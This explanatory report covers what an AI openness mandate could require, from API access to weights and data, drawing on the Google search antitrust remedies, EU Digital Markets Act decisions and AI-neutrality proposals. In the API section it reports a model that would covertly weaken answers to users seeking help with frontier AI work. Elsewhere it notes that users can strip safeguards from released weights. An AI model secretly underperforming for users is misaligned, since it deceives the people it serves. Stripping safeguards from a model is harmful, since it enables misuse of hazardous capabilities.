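# What an AI model openness mandate would cover: API access, fine-tuning, weights, code or training data

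## The parts of an AI model and what a mandate could demand

An AI openness mandate is a legal order or rule that makes the developer of an AI model share one or more parts of it with competitors or the public. Governments have forced companies to share before, most famously in telephony, where one company controlled something its rivals could not do without. The idea has spread to AI because training a leading model takes more money and computing power than most companies can obtain, while many businesses build products on models they do not own. A mandate could give those businesses as little as the right to send requests to a running model, or as much as a full copy of the model and its training data. The benefits to competitors and the dangers of sharing depend on which parts the developer must share.

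### How a developer makes and runs a model

Most leading models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, one small unit (a token) at a time. The developer starts with training data, mostly web pages, books and computer code. Data-processing code then removes duplicates and junk and splits the remaining text into tokens.

The architecture is the model's design. It determines which calculations the model performs on an input, in what order, and how many adjustable numbers, called weights, they use. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The training code feeds text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The training settings determine the size of each shift and the proportions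 of the different kinds of data. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which make it possible to resume after a crash and provide a record of how the model changed.

At the end of this stage, the developer has base weights, which are good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Further training on smaller datasets, known as fine-tuning, produces the final weights. Some of these datasets contain example answers, and others contain preference data, which are records of which of two answers a judge liked better. Developers also use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They use separate evaluation data and code to measure how well the resulting model performs.

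Running the finished model is called inference. Inference code loads the weights onto chips and computes an output for each request. Instead of running the model themselves, most people use a served product, in which the developer adds an interface, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), filters that screen requests and answers, logs, and account controls. The safeguards against misuse are refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls.

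An artifact is any separable part of an AI system that a developer could share. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners, sorts a model's artifacts into datasets, code and weights. It distinguishes the model from the system around it and treats safety measures as an attribute of the system. This distinction matters for a mandate because an order to hand over weights would not include most of the safeguards. Refusal training is built into the weights and is transferred with them, but the filters, monitoring and account controls stay on the developer's servers.

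Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) put computing power first in their list of the parts of AI, ahead of data, source code, weights and system prompts. Unlike the other parts, computing power cannot be copied, so a company that receives the weights of a large model still has to buy or rent the chips to run it.

### The options, and why they do not form one scale

It is convenient to arrange what a mandate could demand as a ladder, from the least handed over to the most.

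| Option | What the competitor receives | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Outputs from the running model | Weights, code, data, safeguards and the power to cut off access |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Outputs from a version trained further on the competitor's own data | All of the above, including the customised weights |
| Weights | A copy of the model, with its architecture, to run and alter anywhere | Training code and training data |
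| Weights with code | The copy, plus the programs for running it and perhaps for training it | Training data |
| Weights, code and data | All of the above, plus a detailed description of the training data or the datasets themselves | Chips, staff and customer relationships |

A small company that sells contract-review software to law firms might build it on another firm's model, which would make the company a downstream developer. With API (application programming interface) access, its software sends each contract to the model developer's servers and gets an analysis back. With hosted fine-tuning, the company can also upload a few thousand contracts marked up by its lawyers to train a customised version of the model, which stays on the developer's servers. If the company has the weights, it can do both jobs on machines it chooses, and its clients' contracts need not go to the model developer.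 Code and training data matter if the company wants to train a model itself or find out why its current one keeps misreading indemnity clauses.

A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whether or not its code and data are public. The data usually are not public. The Open Source AI Definition, a 2024 standard, requires "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included data information. But the same report also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code.

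The ladder is misleading if one reads it as a single scale on which each step includes everything below it. A developer can publish its training code and keep the weights secret. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, is open data that isn't tied to any particular model. A court could order a company to share data when no model is at issue. *Unbundling AI Openness*, a working draft by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, therefore replaces the scale with a matrix in which each component can be more or less open on its own. Ordinary software had one decisive component, the source code, and anyone with it could inspect the program, change it and pass it on. AI has no exact equivalent. Basdevant and colleagues ask, without settling the question, whether the dataset should count as the source code of the weights or whether the model itself is what people would want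 to modify.

The drafter of a mandate has to specify the terms of access as well as the artifact. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that access to each asset can differ by recipient, by purpose and over time. "Release the weights" could mean posting them on the internet or licensing them to three named rivals, for a fee, under a confidentiality agreement.

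### What a competition remedy is for, and who could order one

A remedy is what a court or authority orders to restore competition after finding a violation, or to enforce a competition rule, whereas a fine punishes the company. In the United States, a federal judge can impose a remedy after a company loses an antitrust case, or approve one that the company and the government have negotiated. The European Commission can impose remedies itself, subject to review by the EU's courts. A legislature can act without a violation by writing a sharing duty into law for every firm above a certain size. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) list tools a legislature could use, including nondiscrimination and open-access duties, rate regulation, interoperability rules, and structural separation, which stops one company from owning businesses at several levels of a supply chain.

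Two American precedents show how differently forced sharing can work. The first is a 1956 settlement with the government that required AT&T, then the national telephone monopoly, to license all of its more than 7,800 patents royalty-free. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) reports economists' finding that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, with small and medium-sized companies accounting for a significant share of the new patents. That is encouraging for advocates of mandatory release of weights or code, but the analogy has limits. The settlement also barred AT&T from entering other industries, so newcomers there did not have to compete with it. And because patents are public, the settlement gave other companies permission to use inventions they could already read about, whereas an order to release weights would hand over something secret.

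The other precedent is unbundling under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which required established local telephone companies to let rivals use parts of their networks on nondiscriminatory terms. Nobel and colleagues take their title from this rule and credit it with opening the market without making every entrant lay its own cables. But the established companies still owned and ran the networks, and their rivals depended on them every day. API access and hosted fine-tuning would likewise leave competitors dependent on the model's owner. Weights are more like the patents, because a competitor that has them can carry on without the original owner.

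Forced sharing has a drawback that AT&T's case does not show, which is that a company has less reason to pay for its next advance if rivals can quickly copy it. Corrigan describes an inverted U, in which more competition raises innovation up to a point and then lowers it. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, doubts the case for early intervention altogether. He thinks the deals between large technology platforms and model developers most likely reflect an efficient division of labor, in which the platforms supply capital and computing infrastructure and the developers build models. If he is right, there may be little harm to competition for a remedy to fix.

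As of early December 2026, no court, competition authority or legislature appears to have ordered a developer to release the weights of a leading model. The closest example is an American court's order that Google share some of its search data, reported by PYMNTS. Competition officials have praised openness without requiring it. In September 2025 Gail Slater, as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that a truly open model can promote competition by making a key input available, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). Barnett describes regulators' proposals as concentrating on partnerships and investments. In the summer of 2026 the American administration was instead considering whether to ban or limit open-weight models, and the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against doing so, according to Masnick's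 *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Mozilla reports that Washington decided against a ban.

### Two tests for comparing the options

The test of competitive benefit is which competitors an order would help, in which market, and whether they would stay dependent on the developer. The contract-review company competes in a market for legal software, and cheap, reliable API access may be all it needs. A rival laboratory that wants to build a better general model gets much less from an API, particularly if the terms of service forbid it to train on the outputs. Cloud companies that run models for other people gain only when they can get the weights. A downstream developer can do well for years on another company's API and then lose its business to a price rise, a change of terms or a competing product from the model's owner. Weights remove that risk, but they do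 not make the recipient fully independent. Basdevant and colleagues note that adapting large models takes substantial investment in chips, so openness by itself does not necessarily break up concentrated power.

The test of spread covers who gains a hazardous capability, meaning a model's ability to give serious help with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether the safeguards stay on, and whether anyone can withdraw access later. A developer can watch for misuse and close accounts when it provides a model through an API, but it can do neither once the weights are released. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, add that users can get around a released model's safeguards and fine-tune it to strengthen the abilities the developer tried to contain. Even if an order limited release to a few recipients, the weights might in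 effect become public. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company meant for approved users in 2023, as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools, including an ordinary search engine. If a free model already gives the same help with the same attack, one more release adds little. Seger and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues agree that release is irreversible and that users can strip out safeguards, but they disagree about how much risk this adds. Seger and colleagues expected that for some highly capable models the risks of release would be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly had not measured the marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues judged to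 be low in some cases. Both papers are older than every model now at the frontier, so neither can settle the question for a mandate written today. The relevant measure for such a mandate is the gap in capability between the model it would release and the best one that anybody can already download.

In late 2026 that distance is a matter of months. The strongest models are closed, which means that their developers keep the weights. On the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on December 3 with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on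 cyber* finds that the strongest open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chinese open models are also popular. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese-built, among the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. If these gaps hold, an order to publish the weights of the best closed model on the market would give everyone, including competitors, its general capabilities about three months earlier than they would otherwise have had them, and its cyber capabilities six or seven months earlier. The jump would be larger if the order also covered the stronger models that developers may be holding back.

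## What courts and regulators have ordered companies to share

The orders closest to an AI openness mandate concern Google's search engine. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements alongside search results. Google's contracts with phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers made its search engine the default and kept rivals out of the best positions. Google paid these partners more than $26 billion in 2021, according to Mehta's remedies opinion, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025).

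The plaintiffs were the Justice Department and nearly every state. In October 2024 the Justice Department filed a framework with a long list of remedies it was considering. One was an order to share the indexes, data, feeds and models behind Google's search engine, including the models in its AI search features, "in whole or through an API". That wording covers almost the whole range from API access to handing over the weights. By the remedies hearing in 2025, the plaintiffs still wanted the data Google used to train several models, but they no longer asked for the ranking models themselves.

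### The remedy has to fit the wrong

An antitrust remedy should end the illegal conduct, prevent a repeat, and take away what the company gained, which lawyers call the fruits of the violation. It must be "tailored to fit the wrong creating the occasion for the remedy", a phrase Judge Mehta took from the Microsoft litigation of the early 2000s. A judge therefore may not order a measure just because it would produce the most competition.

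Google used illegal contracts to lock up the places where people start a search. Besides money, it mainly gained what the court called scale, meaning more queries and therefore more records of what people clicked on. A search engine uses those records to learn which pages answer which questions. In a week's sample of 3.7 million distinct phrases typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. For each item on the plaintiffs' list, Judge Mehta asked whether the contracts had helped Google get it and whether sharing it would help rivals compete in search.

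Mehta approved sharing part of Google's search index, the database of web pages from which a search engine picks its results. Witnesses had described an "80-20 problem", in which a new company with enough money can fairly soon build an index that answers 80% of queries, but the rest, known as the long tail, are rare or very specific and depend on obscure pages. Google must therefore give each qualifying competitor a list of the pages in its index, with each page's web address, a note of duplicates, the dates when Google first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score and a flag for device type. The list leaves out the pages' contents, so the competitor still has to write a crawler, fetch the pages and process them. The plaintiffs had wanted regular updates, but each competitor gets only one snapshot, because Mehta thought that seeing once which pages Google considers worth indexing would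 give a rival the start it needed.

The order goes further on user data, which has a closer connection to the illegal contracts. Glue is a huge log of queries, the results Google showed, and what users did next, including where they hovered. RankEmbed is an AI ranking model particularly good at long-tail queries. Google trains it on part of 70 days of search logs and on scores that human raters give to search results. Competitors will get the click-and-query data behind both systems at least twice, because training data goes stale. They will not get the raters' scores, the RankEmbed model or the signals it produces. Mehta stressed when he approved the order that the plaintiffs had not asked for any of these.

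Judge Mehta refused to make Google share any user data used to train its Gemini models. There was little evidence that Google used such data. It had considered pre-training Gemini on search data and decided that the benefit did not justify the cost, although its search team may use some in later training. Nobody showed that this made Gemini's answers better than those of other chatbots. Mehta also refused to make Google disclose the Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things, because Google did not build it directly from user data. He denied the request for advertising data for lack of proof that sharing it would increase competition.

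### Raw data, engineering and the fear of clones

Mehta also distinguished between data that accumulates because many people use a product and what engineers build from it. He thought raw click data would not reveal the "blueprints" of Google's search technology. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which turned his ruling into binding terms on December 5, 2025, exempts trade secrets "such as algorithms, ranking signals, or post-trained LLMs" (fine-tuned language models) from the order on user data.

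The worry behind this limit goes back to the Microsoft case. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The Justice Department and some of the states then reached a settlement that required Microsoft to disclose interfaces and communication protocols that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows. The remaining states wanted Microsoft to disclose much more. An expert report for Microsoft argued that their terms would encourage cloning, because Microsoft's competitors wanted to copy and replace features of Windows and had little interest in working with it.

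A company that knows an interface can send Windows a request and understand the reply, but it still has to write its own product. If it also knows how Windows produces the reply, it can write a substitute for Windows without doing the original research. The trial judge rejected the states' broader demand in 2002, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in 2004. According to Mehta, a key reason was concern that a company will innovate less if it has to share the results. A California Lawyers Association article describes Mehta's own rulings as heavily influenced by the Microsoft decisions.

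Google made the same argument about incentives. Its economist, Kevin Murphy, testified that repeated disclosures over up to ten years would prevent Google from keeping the returns on its investment in search. The plaintiffs' economist, Dr. Chipty, replied that better rivals would push Google to keep innovating, and that the rivals would keep investing because they needed to set themselves apart. Mehta mostly agreed with Chipty, partly because competition in generative AI was forcing Google to spend heavily on search anyway. But he gave Murphy's point enough weight to cut the number of disclosures and remove the provisions that involved Google's ranking technology. A court willing to weaken incentives somewhat so that rivals can get click data may still refuse to order a company to share a finished model, which would weaken them more.

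### Search results through an API

Even with shared data, a competitor needs time to build a search engine, and people who get poor results at the start may not come back. Mehta therefore ordered Google to syndicate its search results to other companies through an API. When someone types a question into a rival search engine, the rival passes it to Google, which sends back its ranked web results and the maps, images and similar content that it already supplies to other customers.

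The plaintiffs had asked for ten years of this service at marginal cost, with everything that a user of Google.com would see and no conditions on how competitors used it. Mehta thought that so much detail would let rivals replicate Google's results page, so he narrowed the terms. Each licence lasts five years. In the first year, a competitor may send Google at most 40% of its American queries, and that limit then falls on a schedule the court will set. Witnesses testified that a new engine could soon answer 80% of queries by itself, which would leave 20% for which it needed help. The record did not show exactly how rare a query must be to count as long-tail, so Mehta doubled the 20% to set the first-year limit.

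Only queries from human users qualify. The plaintiffs also wanted competitors to be able to send synthetic queries, which a company or its software makes up to study the answers, but Mehta found no proof that these improved search quality. He also saw the API as a stopgap for companies building their own engines, and thought they should use the shared data, not the API, to build them. Google may keep its usual bans on scraping and indexing the results. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the judgment, Mehta agreed with Google that competitors should not use the results to train language models. A similar rule in an order about AI models would forbid distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

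The hardest question was price. The plaintiffs proposed marginal cost, which is what Google spends to answer one more query and is little once the index exists. Brave, a small American browser and search company, filed a brief against the proposal even though it competes with Google. It was the only American company besides Google and Microsoft that had built an index that could produce all of its own results. Mehta found the brief's two arguments compelling.

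Brave first argued that a newcomer able to buy Google's results at marginal cost for years could put its own name on them and earn money without building anything. Such a "white label" engine would add a brand to the market but no new technology. Brave also argued that the order would hurt the companies that sell search results in competition with Google, namely Microsoft and Brave itself. Brave has to recover the cost of crawling the web and maintaining an index from the price of each query, and no independent company could match a price that left those costs out. The order would therefore have shrunk or destroyed the kind of competitor it was meant to encourage.

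Mehta therefore rejected marginal cost as the price for search results but accepted it for the index and user data. The difference is sensible because a buyer can sell syndicated results as its own the same day, and companies were already competing to supply them. Raw data is useful only to a company that builds something with it.

The September ruling used both "ordinary commercial terms" and terms no worse than those of Google's other customers as standards. When the parties drafted the judgment, they found that the two differed. DuckDuckGo, a search engine marketed on privacy, feared that Google could reject its privacy requirements as out of the ordinary. OpenAI did not want to display Google's results as ten blue links. In its December opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia mostly chose the second standard. Google must now give a competitor a price no worse than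 any other customer's, and may restrict the display of results only as much as its least restrictive existing contract does.

Google objected that this could bring back the problem Brave had described. Google sometimes sells search results below marginal cost to customers who also take its ads, and it earns the money back on the ads. A competitor could now claim the discount without taking the ads. Mehta thought this unlikely because search engines depend on advertising, but a chatbot company that depends on subscriptions might want the results without the ads.

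### Who qualifies, and where the case stands

The judgment requires Google to share data with "Qualified Competitors", not with the public. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept audits, show a plan to invest and compete in or with the search markets, and pose no risk to US national security. It must requalify every year. The data licence forbids the company to share or sell the datasets without permission, and allows it to use them only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product. A five-person Technical Committee helps supervise these arrangements. The US District Court for the District of Columbia gave the committee access to Google's source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement, but competitors cannot see the code. The judgment took effect in February 2026 and runs for six years.

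Mehta let Google keep paying for default placement, but he limited the contracts to one year and barred exclusive terms. He accepted that a ban on payments might open the market, but it might also cost phone makers and browser developers a great deal of money and lead to higher prices and fewer new products for consumers. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thinks that Mehta did a good job of fitting the remedy to the wrong, except on the scope of the ban on illegal conduct. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* objects that the remedies leave the central conduct, the payments, largely alone. That objection applies to any order to share technology, because a competitor may get better data and still have no way to reach users.

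Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit. In July 2026 the enforcers asked it to uphold the finding of monopoly but reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. If Google wins, its duty to share will end. The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In the trial court, Google says the enforcers' proposals for carrying out the judgment go beyond what Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

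### The European Commission's two decisions

The European Union ordered similar sharing without having to prove a violation. Among other duties, its Digital Markets Act requires very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google has had to comply since March 2024, but at first there was no meaningful uptake. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), Google's original dataset left out between 90 and 100% of unique queries, and Google did not let AI chatbot providers apply for it. After two years of talks, the Commission adopted a decision on July 16, 2026 that specifies what Google must do. Sharing under the decision is due to start in January 2027.

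| Term | American judgment | European decision on search data |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Companies with a plan to invest and compete in or with search or search advertising, including AI companies | Search engines, and chatbots that search the web, with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of service there or, if newer, over €50 million in capital |
| Data | Limited index data once; click-and-query data at least twice | Ranking, query, click and view data, at least seven days old, for up to five years |
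| Search results by API | Yes, for five years, with a falling cap | No |
| Price | Marginal cost for data; for results, no worse than other customers pay | Added cost of sharing, plus a limited return on capital |
| Algorithms and models | Excluded | Excluded |

Much of the European decision covers how Google must anonymise the data. Google must first remove names, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily link one person's queries to each other. It must then delete queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as street addresses and account numbers. Finally, every user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. If only 200 people in a town searched in Portuguese on tablets, Google would have to replace the town with an area large enough to bring the group to 1,000, or leave their queries out. The Commission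 expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

This protection limits how much the data helps competition. Small search engines most need help with rare queries, which are also the most likely to identify somebody. Google's first dataset shows that a company can go so far in the name of privacy that the data becomes useless. Under the American judgment, the plaintiffs choose the privacy safeguards in consultation with the Technical Committee, so they face the same trade-off.

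The price covers what Google spends on preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital used to do so. It normally excludes the cost of collecting the data. Google may add a margin in exceptional circumstances, such as when the recipient is very large, but never for small and medium-sized companies. Brave's objection to white labels is weaker here because the European Commission forbids recipients from using the data to systematically reproduce Google's results.

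Recipients may not train general-purpose AI models with the data either. A chatbot company can use it to train its retrieval system to choose which web pages to fetch, but not to train the model that writes the answer. The American licence has no such express ban for user data. Mehta reads it as allowing competitors to improve their algorithms and products, as long as the aim is a competing product in the relevant markets. The European rule is therefore clearer, and probably stricter, on model training, the use that would matter most to an AI developer.

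A separate decision on the same day covers Android, Google's mobile operating system, which runs on the devices of 60% of EU users. Rival AI assistants have had only restricted access to Android's functions. From July 2027, people will be able to wake another company's assistant with a spoken command and let it book a taxi or suggest a reply in a chat, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google doesn't have to share any part of its Gemini models. The decision helps competitors that already have a good assistant but can't offer it to users on equal terms, a problem that access to search data or model weights wouldn't solve.

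### If the model itself were the source of market power

Both authorities treated AI developers mainly as companies that need protection from Google's power in search, and neither found a monopoly in AI models. Although OpenAI calculated its own share of the American market at about 85% in December 2024, Mehta found that generative AI was "highly competitive", with many new entrants, plenty of capital and constant competition for the lead in quality. A plaintiff seeking the court-ordered release of a model's weights would have to show market power despite this evidence of competition. The gap of only about three months between the best closed and open-weight models would make that harder.

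If a plaintiff proved that the developer had kept its monopoly by paying phone makers to carry only its assistant, the fruits of that violation would, on Mehta's reasoning, include the conversations it collected because people had no other assistant at hand. A court could order the developer to share an anonymised set of them and to answer competitors' requests through an API for a few years. (Proposals to make a developer serve all customers alike do not depend on a violation.) The weights would be a much harder case. Some of the data used to compute them might be a fruit of the illegal contracts, but the weights also reflect the architecture, the training methods and a great deal of lawful investment. The nearest comparison is RankEmbed, an AI model that Google trained partly on data it obtained through illegal contracts, and the plaintiffs in that case asked only for the data, not the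 model.

The Microsoft decisions would be another obstacle. A competitor with the weights would have an exact copy of the product and would not need to imitate it. Copying the file costs next to nothing, so a price based on marginal cost would make the model almost free, and Brave's warning about white labels would apply more strongly than it did to search results.

A different violation could justify a different order. For instance, if a dominant developer had bought a promising rival to keep its model off the market, an order to sell or license that model would closely match the violation. Neither Google order provides guidance on such a case.

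A legislature would not have to meet the test of fit. But the European Commission also did not require Google to share its algorithms or technology, even though it did not need to trace the data to an illegal act. It reasoned that Google would then keep its incentive to innovate while others gained the data they lacked. A legislature that wanted developers to share weights would need a better answer to the incentive problem than either authority has had to give.

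Neither decision involved hazardous capabilities. Click logs can expose people's private lives, but they don't help anyone build a weapon, and the safeguards in both orders depend on a small number of audited recipients who can lose their access. Mehta can also adjust the cap on API queries, and he has said he will reconsider a payment ban if competition does not recover, but he could not take back weights once they had leaked. American courts already require stronger proof of causation before they break up a company, partly because the long-term results are so uncertain, and a judge might well ask for the same before ordering an irreversible release. Mehta declined to ban payments, even though he thought a ban could help restore competition, because of the harm it might do to phone makers, browser developers and consumers. By the same reasoning, a court could refuse to order the release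 of weights because their misuse might harm third parties.

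## Access to a running model through an API

An order to provide API access would leave the weights on the developer's servers. It would therefore avoid the irreversible step of releasing them, which a judge might refuse to order. But it could achieve very little, because two customers who pay the same price for the same model can receive very different services.

### What an API returns and what it can hold back

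Each request to an API contains some text, the name of a model and a few settings, such as the maximum length of the answer. The developer charges for every token it receives and every token it sends back. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the contract-review company sends a 30,000-token contract and receives a 2,000-token analysis, it pays 24 cents for the contract and 8 cents for the analysis.

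The answer an API returns is a small part of what the model computes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, and the servers pick one. A developer can return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, or none. The contract-review company could use these probabilities to decide which clauses to send to a lawyer, such as one where the model gave "30" days' notice a probability of 51% and "60" nearly as much. The model also produces internal activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates between input and output. Researchers study them to find out how a model reached an answer, but commercial APIs normally don't return them.

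Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) calls this text "protected reasoning" and says it can contain information missing from the answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to hide it, even from a customer that only wants to check why the model misread a clause.

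Anthropic charges twice the normal price for a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, which helps a programmer waiting for an answer. Developers also set rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use the model in a given time, and their data terms differ. By default, Anthropic keeps requests to its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and a law firm with confidential contracts may care more about this retention than about price.

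The effect of an API mandate also depends on which model the developer must offer. Open-weight models are close enough to the best closed ones that a developer that made competitors wait three months for each new model would be selling them roughly what they could already download. If a mandate fixed only the price per token, the developer could comply by giving competitors slow, limited access to an old model while running its own products on the newest one.

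Some restrictions are hard to see from outside. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a 319-page safety document. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, according to one paragraph of the document, the model would deliberately weaken its answers to users who asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, without telling them. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. The company apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but did not say it would remove them. It had estimated that they affected about 0.03% of traffic, but that share includes the rival AI developers a mandate might be meant to help. A mandate would need to require companies to disclose such limits and give an independent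 body the means to test for them.

### Proposals for a duty to treat customers alike

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) includes draft legislation that covers most of these terms. It would bar a developer from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers in price, access, speed, rate limits, reliability or the versions of a model they can use. The wording follows the Communications Act of 1934, which governed American telephone companies. English courts have applied a similar duty to inns since at least the fourteenth century.

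The proposal addresses a conflict of interest. Developers that sell access to a model often sell their own products built on it, or own part of a company that does. Ramzanali and Rajan give the example of Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models and has received money from OpenAI's Startup Fund. The contract-review company might well compete with Harvey. If it also used OpenAI's API, OpenAI would profit from giving Harvey better service. Ramzanali and Rajan show only that OpenAI has this incentive, but they also cite an investigation of similar conduct one step up the supply chain, in which the Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had given an AI developer it partnered with priority over a startup for access to leading chips.

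Besides requiring equal terms, the draft would bar developers from favouring their affiliates when computing power is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model, or using confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app. Developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service and on service quality. They could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers did not discriminate unreasonably. They could also refuse customers controlled by foreign adversaries and act against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents.

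Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to pass the rule. They note that a court could also order neutrality as an antitrust remedy, but each order would bind only one developer. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues more broadly for setting duties in advance. Antitrust cases take years, and American courts have narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over the last four decades. Narechania and Sitaraman also reject the common complaint that AI changes too fast to regulate. They argue that products change quickly but the supply chain of chips, cloud computing, models and applications is fairly stable, and that waiting gives the largest companies time to entrench themselves. They expect open-access and nondiscrimination rules to increase innovation, because more companies could build on the same models.

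Critics reply that leadership in AI is too unstable for any developer to exploit it for long. Figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Ramzanali and Rajan quote, give some support to both sides. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of spending on model APIs in 2025, but OpenAI's share had fallen from half at the end of 2023 to 27%, which does not look much like the old telephone monopoly. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers during the months after a major release. This is a real danger for a startup whose product needs the best model available, but much less so for a company that can switch suppliers quickly.

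Equal treatment also doesn't limit the general level of prices, so a developer could double its price for every customer and still comply. Narechania and Sitaraman's wider list of tools includes rate regulation, which would address this, but a regulator would then have to decide how much of the cost of training a model to include in the price of each token. Brave raised the same difficulty about search results, and training costs make it harder.

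The draft sets no minimum size and defines a foundation model so broadly that a small company's spam filter might qualify. A legislature could easily fix these problems. The term "similarly situated" is harder to fix, because customers differ in how much they buy, how long they commit, how well they guard against misuse and who owns them, and every dispute would depend on which differences count. Ramzanali and Rajan say that neutrality should cover a developer's own uses, but the draft protects "customers", and a coding tool made by the developer may not count as one. If it doesn't, the developer could favor its own tool as long as it treated all outside companies alike.

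### Windsurf and the limits of guaranteed access

Windsurf, a startup with a popular AI coding tool, shows how a refusal to supply a model can harm a business that relies on it. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, Windsurf's default model was based on Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. In early May the press reported that the two had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would cut off access to its Claude 3-series Sonnet models within five days. Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors.

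Ramzanali and Rajan describe the case as a cut-off and use it to argue for their rule. The TechCrunch report they cite claimed less in its headline, which was only that Anthropic was limiting Windsurf's "direct access". The difference matters because cloud companies also sold Claude. Anthropic's motive is also open to argument. A spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan add that Anthropic had its own coding tool, Claude Code, to promote. That gave it a further incentive, but Kaplan's explanation is enough to account for the decision.

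OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes a competing coding tool, bought the rest. By November 2025, Windsurf's users could choose from more than 20 models, including Anthropic's.

Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from curtailing Windsurf's access. That is probably right, since the draft has no exception for customers that a rival is about to buy. Whether it should have one is debatable. Anthropic said its capacity was limited, and requiring it to use that capacity to serve a future OpenAI subsidiary would be a strange way to promote competition between the two companies. A milder rule requiring six months' notice to existing customers would have prevented most of the harm, because Windsurf could have moved its users to other models without a crisis. The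 rule would also have to cover companies that use a model through a customer's product. In January 2026, according to press reports that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, Anthropic curtailed the rival developer xAI's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

Even the full neutrality rule would have left Windsurf dependent on Anthropic, which would still have set the price, decided when to retire each model and continued to improve Claude Code. Windsurf would have had no Claude model of its own, and customers would have had no more models to choose from. Guaranteed access can preserve competition among applications, where a startup's advantage is its design or its knowledge of a trade, but it does little for competition among models.

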